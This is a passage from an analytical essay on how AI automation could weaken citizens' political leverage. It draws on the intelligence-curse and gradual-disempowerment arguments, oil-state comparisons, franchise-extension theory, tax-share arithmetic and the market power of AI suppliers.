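In the Turing Trap, people lose political power because nobody needs their work. Drago and Laine give the fullest account of why governments might stop caring about them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work gains by educating them and keeping them healthy. Citizens can also make demands, because the government would suffer if they stopped cooperating. Once AI does the work, the government's revenue comes from AI companies and firms that use AI, and spending on citizens no longer brings a return. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich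 in oil or minerals to have worse government and more poverty.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe more ways governments depend on people. Besides paying taxes, people staff the police, the army, the courts and the civil service, and they can refuse orders. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonizing the soldiers and the part of the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has done at least as much as elections to keep governments roughly in line with what people want. They also fear that AI systems could make so many of the decisions that hardly anyone has much control, an outcome different from rule by a few rich owners.

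Oil states are the main evidence, and they differ a great deal. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

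Neither ruler needed citizens' taxes, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend money to prevent one. People can therefore have influence because they are useful or because they are dangerous, and the intelligence curse directly removes only the first kind of influence.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a similar explanation for why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. They argue that elites feared revolution, and that the poor had no reason to believe promises of better treatment would be kept once the danger had passed. Suppose a revolution would leave each poor person better off by 4 a year, but the poor can credibly threaten one only one year in five. If elites pay each poor person 10 in those years and nothing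 otherwise, the average is 2 a year, which is less than the 4 from a revolution and so isn't enough to prevent one. If the vote lets each poor person secure 6 every year, the poor have no reason to revolt, and elites may prefer this to losing everything.

This theory is partly reassuring about AI, because people keep the vote after the threat that won it has passed, but less so for people who don't have a meaningful vote yet. It also implies that military technology matters as much as jobs. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could have bronze weapons. Iron later armed whole infantries, and power spread more widely. Surveillance and autonomous drones could concentrate it again by letting a government put down a revolt without many soldiers having to obey.

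### Pensioners, voters and oil money

One objection is that many people who don't work already have plenty of political power. Pensioners produce little that governments can tax, yet politicians in most democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to grow old too.

Pensioners show that an individual can have influence without a job, but not that a whole population could. Workers pay for much of what pensioners receive, and many support them because they have retired parents or hope to retire themselves. The owners of AI companies might feel no such connection to everyone else. Pensioners also live in countries whose governments still depend on millions of working people to collect taxes, keep order and run hospitals.

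Citizens of Oman and some other Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel, since their governments provide generous welfare without needing much of their labor. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who buys off the public when threatened can return to repression once the threat fades, and that AI would help rulers detect opposition early. That is a good reason not to rely on an autocrat's generosity, but it has little bearing on countries where voters can remove the government.

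The better argument for optimism in democracies is that the right to vote doesn't legally depend on having a job. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. However, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway's government still depends on its people for most of its revenue and nearly all of its administration, so its example doesn't show what happens when a democracy needs hardly anyone.

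Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend and draft laws, and voters might be unable to understand or challenge them. A government that needed less cooperation from its citizens would also lose less by ignoring protests or restricting civil liberties. Politicians could rely on AI for lawmaking even if everyone had a job, so keeping people in work by favoring augmentation would remove only part of the threat.

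Governments could also tax AI companies or give everyone shares in them. Either policy is easier to win while employers still need most voters' labor. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such policies could keep people prosperous, but expect people would have less say over what the economy produces. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that doesn't. That worry is weaker if several large economies agree on similar taxes, though such agreements are hard to reach.

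The link between work and political power is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from countries that already had poor institutions, and is much weaker than the evidence that automation lowers some workers' pay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, also points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress slows while employers still need many people, the argument for them is much weaker.

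### When AI can do all the essential work

The political argument is strongest in the extreme case that Restrepo models, in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. In that case, total wages hold up, but labor's share of income falls toward zero.

This could affect a government through its tax revenue. Suppose an economy produces 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the government taxes wages at 25 percent and other income at 5 percent, roughly the American rates mentioned earlier. AI then raises output to 1,000 without changing total wages.

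| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Other income | 40 | 940 |
| Tax on wages | 15 | 15 |
| Tax on other income | 2 | 47 |
| Share of taxes that comes from wages | 88% | 24% |

The government's revenue more than triples, so it could easily afford to treat people better. But three-quarters of that revenue would come from the owners of capital, and the government would have more reason to worry about offending them than about a strike. If political power depends on who pays taxes, workers would therefore lose power even though their wages are steady. If it depends on votes, the extra revenue is an opportunity for voters to demand a much larger budget for schools, health care or a universal income.

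Most economies may be far from this case for some time. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses a model by Korinek and colleagues to describe the American economy in 2030. In scenarios where AI at most doubles the normal rate of growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than in any previous period. In those scenarios, society is much richer, and the problem is how to share the gains.

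In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to use the time available to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

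If they are right, voters have more time to secure a share of AI's gains while they still have leverage. But some changes don't have to wait for institutions to adapt. Neely notes that a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and that nobody is in a position to object. An employer can cut junior hiring years before it works out how to reorganize around AI, and by the time it works that out, it may have fewer people who could do the work without AI. Slow change could also be harder to resist than sudden change, because there may never be a single decision for voters to oppose.

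### The companies that supply AI

Employers have to buy the AI from someone whether they augment workers or automate them. For example, the software company whose developers doubled their output was soon spending far more on one AI coding tool.

Suppose a worker produces output worth 100 and costs the employer 80. An assistant that raises the worker's output to 130, with no change in pay, is worth up to 30 to the employer. An agent that does the whole job is worth up to 80, because it saves the cost of the worker. A supplier with no competitors could therefore charge much more for automation. But if rivals sell equally good assistants and agents for 10, no supplier can charge more than 10 for either. In this example, competition between suppliers matters more than whether employers use the product to augment workers or automate them.

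Anthropic's figures suggest that AI suppliers can earn well from both augmentation and automation. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as those from the worst-paid third. Part of the reason is that users go back and forth with Claude more often, so helping well-paid people with their work can bring in a good deal of money. The kinds of output that users delegate most also tend to use the most tokens. The tasks that businesses use Claude for most tend to be relatively expensive, which suggests that they care more about what a model can do than about its price. If so, the best supplier may have some power over prices, but the pattern could also mean that the most valuable tasks happen to need more computing.

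Suppliers have influence beyond the prices they set. Anthropic can publish these figures because it can see in aggregate what its customers use Claude for, and the same information could help it choose which products to sell next. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to take a cut of nearly all economic activity by selling AI to other firms, and then to compete directly with some of those firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that money to shape policy and public opinion.

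Augmentation limits the software supplier's power as long as employers can go back to working without the tool. For example, an airline can refuse a price increase for diagnostic software if its technicians can still diagnose faults themselves. If it has stopped training technicians to do this, it has to pay the new price or find another supplier, even though it still employs technicians and the software still only advises them.
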